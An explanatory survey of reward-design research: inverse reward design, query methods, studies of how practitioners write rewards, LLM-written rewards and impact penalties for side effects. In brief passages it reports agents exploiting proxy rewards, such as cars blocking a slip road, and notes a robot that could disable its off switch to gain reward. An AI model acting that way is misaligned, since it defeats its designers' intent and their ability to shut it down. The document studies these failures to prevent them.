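Engineers usually want one reward function that works in many environments, and a change that fixes one often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment. Their method, *independent reward design*, treats each proxy as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the likelihoods:

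P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w, M̃_N)

Each likelihood is the one from inverse reward design. Suppose Alice's true penalty for a cell of grass is 1.5, and the robot that loses a point per step must choose between 6 cells of dirt and a 4-cell route with 3 cells of grass. She wants it to take the dirt route. Any penalty above two thirds produces that choice, so she might write 5. On a second map, the dirt route is 10 cells long, and she would rather the robot cross the grass. Any penalty below 2 produces that choice, so she might write 0, since she doesn't have to find one number that works on both maps. Taken literally, the two penalties contradict each other, and their average of 2.5 gives the wrong route on the second map. If the robot instead treats them as evidence of which route she wants on each map, they imply that the true penalty is between two thirds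 and 2.

The multiplication is valid only if the designer's errors on different maps are unrelated. If she makes the same mistake each time, the agent counts it as several independent pieces of evidence.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method on people. In one study, 30 participants recruited online used sliders to set reward weights for five gridworld maps, once with a separate reward for each map and once with a single reward for all five. In a second study, 60 participants set weights for how far a simulated seven-joint robot arm should stay from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and the table. Averaged over both studies, separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, and participants found them easier to write. Part of this advantage could have come from the inference rather than the separate rewards, so the researchers also applied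 the same inference to the single rewards. This improved the single rewards, but the separate rewards still did better.

The advantage depended on how the problem divided up. In follow-up gridworld studies, separate rewards took 25.7% less time on average and led to 43.6% less regret, and some conditions showed little or no benefit:

- *Terrains per map.* Separate rewards did better when each map had three or four of the five terrains. With only two, both ways were easy, and with all five, each map was as complicated as the whole problem. In both cases the two methods did about equally well.
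- *Difficulty of each map.* When few settings of the sliders produced the right path on a given map, the improvement in regret was smaller and no longer statistically significant.
- *Number of maps.* Separate rewards led to lower regret with three, five, seven or nine maps, but they saved a significant amount of time only with five.

In all these studies, participants saw the correct path first and then looked for weights that would produce it. This made the results comparable, but it also meant the studies measured how well people turn a known behaviour into numbers. Participants could not forget the vase, because the path on the screen already avoided it.

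### Letting the agent choose the environment

A designer who has forgotten something will have trouble choosing an environment that reminds her of it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the agent choose the environments instead. Engineers write a reward, eventually run into a case where it fails, and revise it. The paper's method looks for those cases during development.

After each proxy, the agent updates its posterior and samples possible environments. It then asks the designer for a new proxy in the sampled environment with the highest expected information gain. For the flight agent, a good environment would offer a $6 overnight nonstop flight and an $8 daytime one, because the agent would buy a different ticket with a red-eye penalty of 0 than with a penalty of 3. Informative environments also tend to be ones where the current proxy fails, because when the remaining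 candidate rewards favour different behaviours, the behaviour the proxy produces can satisfy only some of them.

In the test task, a self-driving car had to merge into the left lane of a simplified three-lane motorway with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, including speed, control effort and distance from other cars. The agent could choose among about 274,000 starting arrangements. To make one proposal, it compared 64 of them under 500 candidate rewards, which took about four minutes. He and Dragan compared choosing proposals by information gain with choosing them at random and with choosing the most crowded roads. With simulated designers, information gain led to lower regret than either alternative. Some of the most useful roads were nearly empty, including one where the car crashed with only two others around.

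He and Dragan then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for the driving they preferred. There was no known true reward to compare against, so they counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, speeding, braking too hard or leaving the road. Rewards designed on the roads the agent proposed led to the fewest violations on new roads. The experts also rated the car's behaviour on the proposed roads, and several of the worst-rated examples broke none of the seven rules. In some of these, the car narrowly missed another car. I think the method comes closest here to recovering a preference that nobody had written down, because the experts objected to behaviour that the rules allowed.

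| Method | What the designer does | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Picks one of a few rewards, or sets a few weights, for one environment | The right features, and a training environment that contains them |
| Independent | Writes a reward for each environment | The right features, and a set of environments that each contain some of them |
| Assisted | Writes or revises a reward for each environment the agent proposes | The right features, a simulator, and a large set of possible environments |

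Active inverse reward design requires the least writing, but the designer has to compare two outcomes she may dislike. Assisted design requires more writing, but it shows her failures she had not imagined. If a failure reveals a missing feature, she can add it, and the agent then recomputes its posterior from all her earlier proxies with the new feature included. But if the simulator generates only cars and traffic cones, the agent will never propose a road with a child on it. He and Dragan say that assisted design works best when the development environments cover everything the car will meet.

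### Asking about what the teaching neglected

Newer work combines these questions with a diagnosis of what a person failed to teach. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations, not proxies. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at varying distances, either because she doesn't care about the laptop or because she had too much else to attend to. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, because the model multiplies the weight of each feature by the attention she paid to it, and the product is zero if either one is.

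The robot therefore looks for features that varied more than they would have if the demonstrator had been trying to control them. A language model removes those that seem irrelevant to the task, and the robot names the rest and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, the learned reward improved only when the robot named the neglected feature, and the improvement was small, about 0.02 on a scale where the range of possible rewards is 1. The reward got slightly worse when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and also when the robot first showed participants what it had learned so far. Watching an agent misbehave therefore does not always show a person what to correct, although these participants saw an ordinary run, not one chosen to expose a failure.

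Demonstrating with a robot arm is also tiring. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu had the robot show two trajectories and ask which one the person preferred. The robot keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses questions by information gain, which leads it to ask about the neglected features without further instruction. In simulation, this beat standard preference questions by 13.0% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% at best. In a study with another 12 people, the revised starting beliefs and a sentence naming the neglected feature each improved the learned reward, and they worked best together.

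However, naming a feature had a drawback. When a single feature was neglected and the simulated person considered only that feature, the results improved at first and then declined. The answers showed that the person cared about the feature, but not how much it mattered relative to the others. One participant raised the same problem and was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the rest.

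These methods still need a simulator or a stock of recorded trajectories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method that needs neither. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and write a short list of features with plausible ranges. The system then makes up pairs of outcomes by choosing values within those ranges, and asks which outcome in each pair is better. For example, it might compare a long, strict lockdown with few critical cases to a milder one with more. The outcomes in each pair differ in at most two features.

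Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how closely the learned reward's ranking of real trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement. On one insulin-dosing task, a language model that wrote the reward directly from a detailed description scored 0.21. The question-based method scored 0.84 when another language model answered its questions using the same description. It also did better in most, but not all, of the other comparisons. No people answered the questions, so we don't know whether people could judge imagined outcomes, some of which are physically impossible.

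### Does an answer still count as an unstated preference?

When Alice answers a feature query by moving a slider marked "red-eye", she states her preference as explicitly as the price weight she wrote at the start. When she chooses between the $6 and $8 flights instead, the agent infers the penalty from her choice, and she may never think about red-eyes in general. In both cases, the agent knew to ask because somebody had put overnight legs on its list of features. I think the questions recover preferences the designer left unstated, but only for features someone thought to include. They are still more than a convenience, because red-eyes hadn't come to Alice's mind, and she could answer at once when the agent brought them up.

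The number of possible questions is a more practical problem, since nobody wants to be asked about everything that should stay as it is. Choosing questions by information gain does not solve this by itself, because it gives equal weight to all uncertainty about the reward, including uncertainty about things that will never affect what the agent does. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) instead uses *minimax regret*, which measures uncertainty by how much reward the agent could lose in the worst case. This focuses the questions on the parts of the reward that matter most for the agent's decisions.

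Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, apply that rule to side effects. Their agent may change only what the user has explicitly allowed. In their example, it has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and the others involve opening a door and perhaps moving one of two boxes. A third box and another door are never worth touching, whatever the user would say about the other features, so the agent doesn't ask about them. If it may ask about only a few features, it chooses the ones that minimize its worst-case loss compared with the best question it could have asked. Their later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, considers an agent that has no plan it knows is safe. The agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or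 proves that none exists.

With this default, the agent treats the user's silence as a prohibition, so an unmentioned vase is safe even if the agent never asks about it. However, until someone answers its questions, the agent may take a slow route or find no permitted route. The default also protects only the features in the agent's own description of the room. If that description omits the vase, the agent can break it without detecting a change.

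## Do real designers choose rewards as the method assumes?

Every inference about Alice so far has relied on a picture of how she chooses her proxy reward. If she chooses in some other way, the proxy is evidence of something else. Inverse reward design makes four assumptions about her:

- She knows what her proxy will make the agent do in the training environment.
- The agent knows which environment that was.
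- She picks close to the best proxy from a set of alternatives, and the agent knows the set.
- Her errors are random. She makes large ones less often than small ones, but has no habitual mistake.

### What practitioners do

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had written a reward function in the past year. Fifteen had used one written by somebody else, and ten had specified what the task should achieve (they could give several answers). Twenty-two then refined the reward by trial and error, and 18 judged it by watching the trained agent. This suits inverse reward design, because a designer who has watched her agent knows what the proxy does where she tested it.

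The team also observed 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, who had an hour to write a reward for a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's hungry and thirsty agent. The agent should avoid hunger but can't eat while thirsty. Food is in one corner of a small grid and water in another, and each meal keeps hunger away for only one step. Each expert's reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Food and water moved to new corners whenever an expert trained a new agent, and the reward was supposed to work for every layout. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 led to the best behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

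Booth and colleagues say this supports inverse reward design, since a reward that is right in some layouts should be evidence only about those layouts. But the agent would still have to estimate which layouts each expert had in mind.

The agent also needs to know how the designer's test agent learned. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents avoided hunger. Lowering the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a ranking almost unrelated to the first, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. The experts had also tuned their rewards to one learner. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

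Published work often doesn't fully describe the rewards it uses. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive, and the reviewers had to ask the other nine teams for the missing details. All eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

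Knox and colleagues could score two imaginary drives with nine of the ten rewards, including one for a racing game. Seven of the nine scored a car that crashes halfway to its destination above one that stays parked. By the team's rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. These rewards would be dangerous if a car simply maximised them, and that danger is the argument for inverse reward design. If the cars drove well in training, a low penalty for crashing is no worse than Alice's zero for lava. But if they collided often, an agent that assumes the training behaviour was nearly the best possible would infer that people don't much mind collisions.

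### How close to the best?

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, gave 11 practitioners an easier job on the same hungry and thirsty task. The participants saw a ranking of 12 runs, which they believed came from a domain expert, and chose which of two finished rewards matched it better. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

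They did much better, at 93%, when they also saw an alignment score for each reward. Ignoring ties, the score is the share of pairs of runs that the reward and the expert rank the same way, minus the share they rank differently. Suppose a driving reward gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A 90% chance of arriving with a 10% chance of crashing averages 4 points, so the reward ranks that gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. If the reward and the expert disagree on that pair but agree on the other five of the six, the score is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

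These percentages give a rough value for β, the designer's reliability. A noisily rational person picks the better of two options with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference in true reward. A success rate of 65% implies that β × gap is about 0.6, and 93% implies about 2.6. The same people therefore look four times as reliable when they have the score. Participants also varied widely without the score, as three made no mistakes and six did no better than chance. An agent that uses a single β for all designers will greatly overestimate how reliable some of them are.

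Writing a reward from scratch is harder. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the alignment score and in 20% if not. Only five people worked without the score, and the standard error of their average, also 20 points, implies that one of them wrote a reward that nearly always worked and the other four wrote rewards that almost never did. These four chose nothing close to the best proxy, although the study assumed that the eight features were sufficient and the participants adjusted their weights about 50 times on average.

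### Alternatives the designer never considered

The experts in Booth and colleagues' study could set each of the four numbers to any of 41 values, which gives about 2.8 million possible rewards. On average, they tried 4.1 of these. If the agent's set of possible proxies includes all 2.8 million, the agent treats every reward an expert never tried as one the expert decided against.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study what happens when an agent is wrong about the options a person had. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that thinks the shopper considered both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

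Alice's robot can make the same mistake about grass. Suppose three routes lead to the target, each six cells long, with 0, 3 and 5 cells of grass. Every grass cell costs Alice 2 points. Her first draft of the reward sends the robot over 5 grass cells and her second sends it over 3. She runs out of time and keeps the second. The robot starts out thinking it equally likely that a grass cell costs her 2 points or gains her 2 points. With β = 1, its conclusion depends on which routes it thinks her proxies could have produced:

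| Grass cells on the routes the robot thinks she chose from | Probability that she dislikes grass |
|---|---|
| 3 or 5 (her real options) | 0.98 |
| 0, 3 or 5 | 0.12 |
| 0 or 3 | 0.002 |

In the last row, a designer who dislikes grass would have picked the 3-cell route with probability e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁰) ≈ 0.002, and one who likes grass would have picked it with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁰) ≈ 0.998. The robot becomes almost certain that the designer likes grass, when in fact the designer dislikes it, and will look for grass on the next map.

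Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated people who gave demonstrations on four grids. They measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the person's real set of options. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so most errors did no harm. Losses were worst, averaging 2.06 and reaching 24.7, when the person's set lacked the best option and the person's and robot's sets each contained options that the other lacked, as in the last row. When the robot's set contained all the person's options plus extra ones that included the best, the average loss was 0.23. The team therefore suggests assuming too many options rather than too few. Inverse reward design can do this by allowing every possible proxy, but the middle row shows that the conclusion can still be wrong. A log of Alice's discarded drafts would help more. So would the short lists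 in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, because the agent wrote them and therefore has a record of the options.

### Rewarding a stepping stone as if it were the goal

The *value* of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there onward, while its reward is what the agent collects for a single step. Water has value for the hungry and thirsty agent because it makes eating possible, but drinking is not the aim. Most of Booth and colleagues' experts (83%) set their numbers by asking how good each state was, and only 30% remarked that rewards add up over time. One of them reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, and better to be free of thirst than of hunger, and wrote this reward:

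| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

These numbers are a sensible ranking of how promising the four states are, but they fail as rewards for each step when the food is far from the water. Suppose the walk takes nine steps and, for simplicity, thirst always comes after ten meals. An agent that goes back and forth gains 10 from the meals, loses 9 on the thirsty walk to the water and gains 2.7 on the walk back, for a total of 3.7 in 28 steps. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gains 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 in the same time, so the best policy under this reward is never to eat.

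Inverse reward design infers different things from these numbers depending on the layout. If the walk takes three steps, going back and forth earns 10 − 3 + 0.9 = 7.9 in 16 steps and drinking earns 4.8. The proxy then produces an agent that eats, and inverse reward design correctly infers that food matters. If the agent believes the walk took nine steps, it treats constant drinking as nearly what the designer wanted. Suppose it compares two candidate rewards, one that gives 1 point for each step without hunger and one that gives 1 point for each step without thirst. Over 28 steps, going back and forth gives 10 steps without hunger and 19 without thirst, and drinking gives 0 and 28. If the designer's only other option was a proxy that would have produced an agent that eats, and β = 1, the designer would have chosen the actual proxy with probability 0.00005 under the hunger candidate and 0.9999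 under the thirst candidate. The agent becomes almost certain that the designer doesn't care about food. Even with β = 0.1, it gives the thirst candidate a probability of 0.73.

This expert had probably not foreseen the behaviour that inverse reward design relies on. The expert had thought about the numbers, but the method ignores them. The mistake is also too common to count as random error, so an agent can't safely follow Ratner and colleagues in multiplying the evidence from several maps.

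*Potential-based shaping* is a safe way to reward an intermediate step. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which can be her estimate of its value, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. The agent then gains a bonus when it reaches the water and loses it when it leaves. Over a long run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so they don't change which behaviour is best. Knox and colleagues found that designers seldom use this method. Thirteen of the 19 papers they reviewed rewarded habits of good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, and none of the eight they examined closely offered any guarantee that this was harmless. On an empty road, a reward for keeping to the middle and a reward for safety can produce the same driving, so inverse reward design would rightly leave both possibilities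 open. Booth and colleagues suggest extending inverse reward design with a model of designers' systematic errors.

### Correcting the proxy with more data

An agent can also check the proxy against other evidence instead of modelling the designer more closely. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) writes the true reward as the proxy plus a correction. Its program trains an agent on the current reward and pairs the agent's runs with runs from an existing policy, which may be mediocre. A judge picks the better run in each pair, the program adjusts the correction, and the cycle repeats. The program keeps the correction close to zero wherever the proxy already ranks a pair correctly. Where the proxy is wrong, the program tends to lower the reward for the worse run, because proxies that agents exploit usually reward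 something too much. In the hunger example, subtracting 0.3 from the reward for every drink would stop the constant drinking, while an agent that eats would lose the 0.3 only once per trip.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their method on four tasks with bad proxies. In one, a reward for average speed led automated cars to block a motorway slip road so that nobody could merge. They point out that inverse reward design assumes the proxy leads to nearly optimal behaviour, which these proxies did not. On all four tasks, their method eventually matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch. However, all the comparisons between runs were made by a program that knew the true reward and whose errors were noisily rational. The method therefore still relies on a model of human error, although comparing two runs is easier than writing a reward.

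In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2025) consider fields such as medicine and law, where expert data is scarce but proxy data is plentiful. They prove that proxy data that meets certain conditions reduces the amount of expert data needed. Without such conditions, it is often unclear whether proxy data helps.

### When a language model writes the reward

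Language models can write rewards too. In a system called Eureka, a model writes several reward programs, an agent trains on each, and the model revises the one whose agent scored highest. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a round in which Eureka wrote eight rewards for a button-pressing task. The agent trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, while the agent trained on the worst never succeeded.

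Some assumptions of inverse reward design hold better when a model designs the reward than when a person does. The agent can be given the simulator and a log of every reward the model tried, so it doesn't have to guess the training environment or the alternatives. But Eureka selects rewards by their score on a benchmark, so its choice is evidence about the benchmark and not directly about what anyone wants. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. If the score ignores force, the agent can't infer from the choice of that reward how much force is acceptable. An agent that mistook it for a person's choice could conclude that the patient doesn't mind being pressed that hard.

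Later rounds mostly adjust the weights of existing terms, so anything the first draft omits is likely to stay missing. Which reward the system chooses also depends on when it chooses. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) paused a robot's training at several points and briefly continued it under each of three rewards. While the robot was still unskilled, the comparison was unstable or favoured a reward full of hints, but later it favoured one closer to the actual task.

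Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to recover some of what the score omits by having a model watch videos of the robot and describe what went wrong. When they asked for a humanoid robot that gently pushes a package to a target, Eureka's reward produced one that threw the package, while their own system's robot pushed it as instructed. Video also misses some failures. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated from video how well robots had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks, but only at 0.36 for care tasks such as scratching an itch, where success depends on forces that a viewer can't see.

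## How can an agent read preferences from the state it finds?

Some of the designers in these studies wrote rewards under which the best policy was never to eat. The state of a room isn't open to that kind of mistake, because people have usually lived there for a while before a robot arrives, moving what they wanted moved and walking round what they wanted kept. Shah and colleagues argue that the room's state is therefore already optimised for what people want, so the robot can learn from it before anyone writes a reward.

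Rohin Shah described the idea in a later interview on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. In his example, a robot that knows physics but nothing about people comes to Earth for the first time. It finds glasses of liquid that a small push would tip over. It also finds unbroken vases on tables from which they could easily fall, even though broken vases are very hard to put back together. Atoms don't end up arranged like this by chance, so if the robot learns that somebody has been arranging them, it can ask what that person wanted.

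Shah and Krasheninnikov explain the inference in terms of effort. A vase in a busy room stays intact only if people make an effort not to break it. Under most reward functions they wouldn't, so an intact vase suggests that they care about it. The vase would collect dust under nearly every reward function, so the dust isn't evidence that Alice likes dusty vases. The robot must know that dust settles by itself, or it would conclude that Alice had been putting it there. *HarvestBench* (2026) also treats effort as evidence, but about language models. It measures how much fuel an agent will spend to avoid killing animals that its task never mentions, because what a model says about animals measures something different.

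### Three crossings and a whole vase

Suppose Alice crossed the small room once before the robot came. She could go straight, which carried a penalty of 2 and would have broken the vase, or go round, which carried a penalty of 4. The robot didn't see her cross, but it finds the vase whole. Since she crossed only once, she must have taken the detour, so the odds that she cares about the vase are the same as when the robot watched her take it. With β = 1, the vase stays whole with probability 0.119 if Alice is indifferent to it and 0.953 if breaking it adds a penalty of 5. Starting from even priors, the probability that she cares rises to 0.89.

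If Alice crossed three times, the vase survived only because she went round it every time. The probability of that is 0.119³ ≈ 0.002 if she is indifferent and 0.953³ ≈ 0.86 if she cares. This raises the posterior probability that she cares to 0.998. Without seeing any demonstrations, the robot has learned as much as it would have from three.

A broken vase is harder to interpret because Alice could have broken it on any of the three crossings, so the robot has to add the probabilities for each. If Alice cares about the vase, the probability that she breaks it is 0.047 + 0.953 × 0.047 + 0.953² × 0.047 ≈ 0.136. If she is indifferent, it is 0.998. The robot therefore assigns a probability of 0.12 to her caring, compared with 0.05 if she had crossed only once. An accident becomes more likely with each crossing, so a broken vase is weaker evidence of indifference in a well-used room.

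Suppose the room also has a carpet, and walking on it leaves no mark. The carpet looks the same whether Alice enjoys walking on it or avoids it, so the state is equally likely under both candidates and the posterior equals the prior. The lava weight dropped out of inverse reward design for the same reason. If walking did leave marks, the carpet's condition would be evidence of her preference. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or over a carpet. The robot finds the carpet untrodden and can reasonably infer that people have been keeping off it.

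### Adding up every possible past

Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The robot observes one state, s₀, and assumes that Alice had been acting for T steps, starting from a state s_−T. It knows the transition probabilities and the features, but not the weights w that Alice gives to the features. At each step, she picks an action a in state s with probability

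π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q_t(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all her actions a′

Q_t(s, a) is the value of taking that action and then carrying on in the same noisy way:

Q_t(s, a) = w·φ(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′)

V_t(s) = ln Σ exp(Q_t(s, a))

V is a soft maximum, which is close to the largest Q when one action is much better than the others. There is no β in these formulas because doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β. The probability of a complete past is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of every action and every result:

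P(past | w) = P(s_−T) × Π π_t(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The robot did not see the past, so it sums over all the pasts that end in the state it found:

P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(past | w)

It then looks for the weights that make s₀ most probable, by starting somewhere and repeatedly moving the weights in the direction that raises ln P(s₀ | w) fastest. That direction is the gradient, ∇. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, and the gradient of each term P(past | w) is P(past | w) × ∇ ln P(past | w). Dividing P(past | w) by P(s₀ | w) gives the probability of that past, given the state the robot found. So

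∇ ln P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(past | s₀, w) × ∇ ln P(past | w)

The last factor is the gradient that inverse reinforcement learning would use if the robot had watched that particular past. RLSP therefore averages these gradients over all the demonstrations Alice might have given, weighting each by its probability.

When each action has only one possible result, the gradient for one past is the feature counts along that past minus the feature counts expected under the current weights for someone who starts in the same place. In the single-crossing example, with a weight of 0 on broken vases, the only past that fits contains no breakages, while the current weights predict an average of 0.88 breakages. The gradient is therefore −0.88, and the robot lowers the weight. At a weight of −5, the gradient has shrunk to −0.05. It never reaches zero, because a stronger dislike of broken vases always makes an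 unbroken vase slightly more likely.

A prior keeps the weight from falling forever. Shah and colleagues used a bell-shaped one. If it is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the weight is about −0.8 after one crossing and −2.9 after ten. The detour takes the robot 2 extra steps, so if it weighs steps as Alice does, it would still break the vase at −0.8 but go round it at −2.9. A robot can therefore draw the right conclusion about Alice and still act wrongly, because the prior made the conclusion too weak.

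With five actions and 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion sequences of actions, so nobody could list the possible pasts one by one. But many sequences pass through the same state at the same time, so the algorithm works forward step by step and keeps only each state's probability and a running total for the gradient. It still needs a list of all the states, which is practical only in small worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later replaced the list with neural networks.

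The robot can learn so much from one state only because it already knows a great deal. In the TalkRL interview, Shah stressed that it has to know how hard it is to reassemble a vase, since otherwise an intact vase is no more surprising than a broken one. The features used to define the reward matter as much. If Alice's reward could be any function of the state, the best explanation of s₀ would be that she wanted exactly s₀, and the robot would learn nothing it could use elsewhere.

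RLSP also returns a single best set of weights, so the robot can't tell how certain each weight is. Shah and colleagues tried a version that samples from the full posterior, but found it slower and noisier and didn't test it further. They suggest that the robot could use the full posterior to make risk-averse plans or to ask Alice about the features it is still uncertain about.

### Putting a price on change

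A robot can also protect the vase without inferring anything about Alice, by paying a price for whatever it changes. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), such an *impact penalty* has two parts, a *baseline* state to compare with and a measure of how far the current state deviates from it. The robot then maximises

task reward − λ × deviation from the baseline

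where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, *relative reachability*, is the average loss of access to other states:

deviation = (1/N) Σ max(R(baseline; x) − R(now; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N states x, and R(s; x) measures how easily the robot can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the robot can ever get there and 0 if it can't.

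Alice's six-cell room has 11 states. The robot can be in any of six cells when the vase is broken, but in only five when it is whole, because it can't enter the vase's cell without breaking it. Breaking the vase makes the five states with a whole vase permanently unreachable, so the deviation is 5/11 ≈ 0.45. Under Alice's proxy, the straight route earned 8 and the detour 6. If the penalty applies once, any λ above 4.4 makes the detour the better choice, without anyone having to specify that vases matter. The deviation also increases with the number of vases broken, whereas a penalty only for making the baseline itself unreachable would be the same for a hundred broken vases as for one.

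Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by what the robot could still achieve. Their *attainable utility* penalty uses a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, and adds up how much an action changes the robot's prospects under each of them, compared with doing nothing:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is the highest total reward the robot could go on to earn under Rᵢ. Dividing the penalty by the total the robot could earn after doing nothing makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant. These rewards can even be random. Spilt paint gets in the way of many goals, so a robot that keeps its options open for arbitrary goals will probably also keep them open for the right one. In one gridworld, where the robot had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, five random rewards were enough. *Avoiding Side Effects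 in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later showed that a single random reward was enough in much larger worlds.

The attainable utility penalty applies to gains as well as losses in what a robot can achieve. A robot about to be switched off can achieve much more if it disables the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

Choosing the baseline turned out to be awkward, and each option that these researchers tried has its own way of going wrong:

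- *The state at the start.* In a sushi restaurant built as a gridworld, the robot takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it, because eating is irreversible.
- *The state if the robot had never acted.* A robot earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. It saves the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without it.
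- *The state if the robot had done nothing in the last step.* This avoids both problems, provided the robot also looks ahead for delayed effects. But a car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seats changes nothing.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) leaves the choice of baseline to others and notes that in many settings the right one may not be obvious. Shah and colleagues explain that inaction looks attractive because people have already arranged a room to suit themselves, so most changes make it worse. If that is the reason, a robot might do better to infer what people wanted when they arranged it.

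An impact penalty must also allow the changes people want. Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so λ must be high enough to protect the vase but low enough to permit the omelette. This can work when the designer has assigned a large reward to the omelette, but it can't work for a change that Alice wants and hasn't mentioned, because no reward offsets the penalty.

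### Five small worlds

A robot that maximised only the reward inferred from s₀ would usually do nothing, because the inference assumes that s₀ is what Alice was aiming for. Shah and colleagues therefore also gave their robot an incomplete proxy reward. The robot maximised the inferred reward plus λ times the proxy, although the two can conflict. They compared it with a robot that maximised only the proxy, one that was penalised for any deviation from the features of s₀, and one that used relative reachability.

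| World | Literal proxy | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
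| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the *vase in the way* example, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight because Alice had walked through the room without breaking one. It also mistakenly gave carpets a small positive weight, because the robot knew where Alice had started and finished, and the usual paths between those points cross carpets.

The *toy train* runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the deviation penalty broke it immediately, because breaking the train stops its position from changing. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, because the train moves regardless of what Alice wants and so its position isn't evidence of her preferences. This partly answers Krakovna and colleagues, who expected RLSP to interfere with moving objects because it uses the starting state as its baseline.

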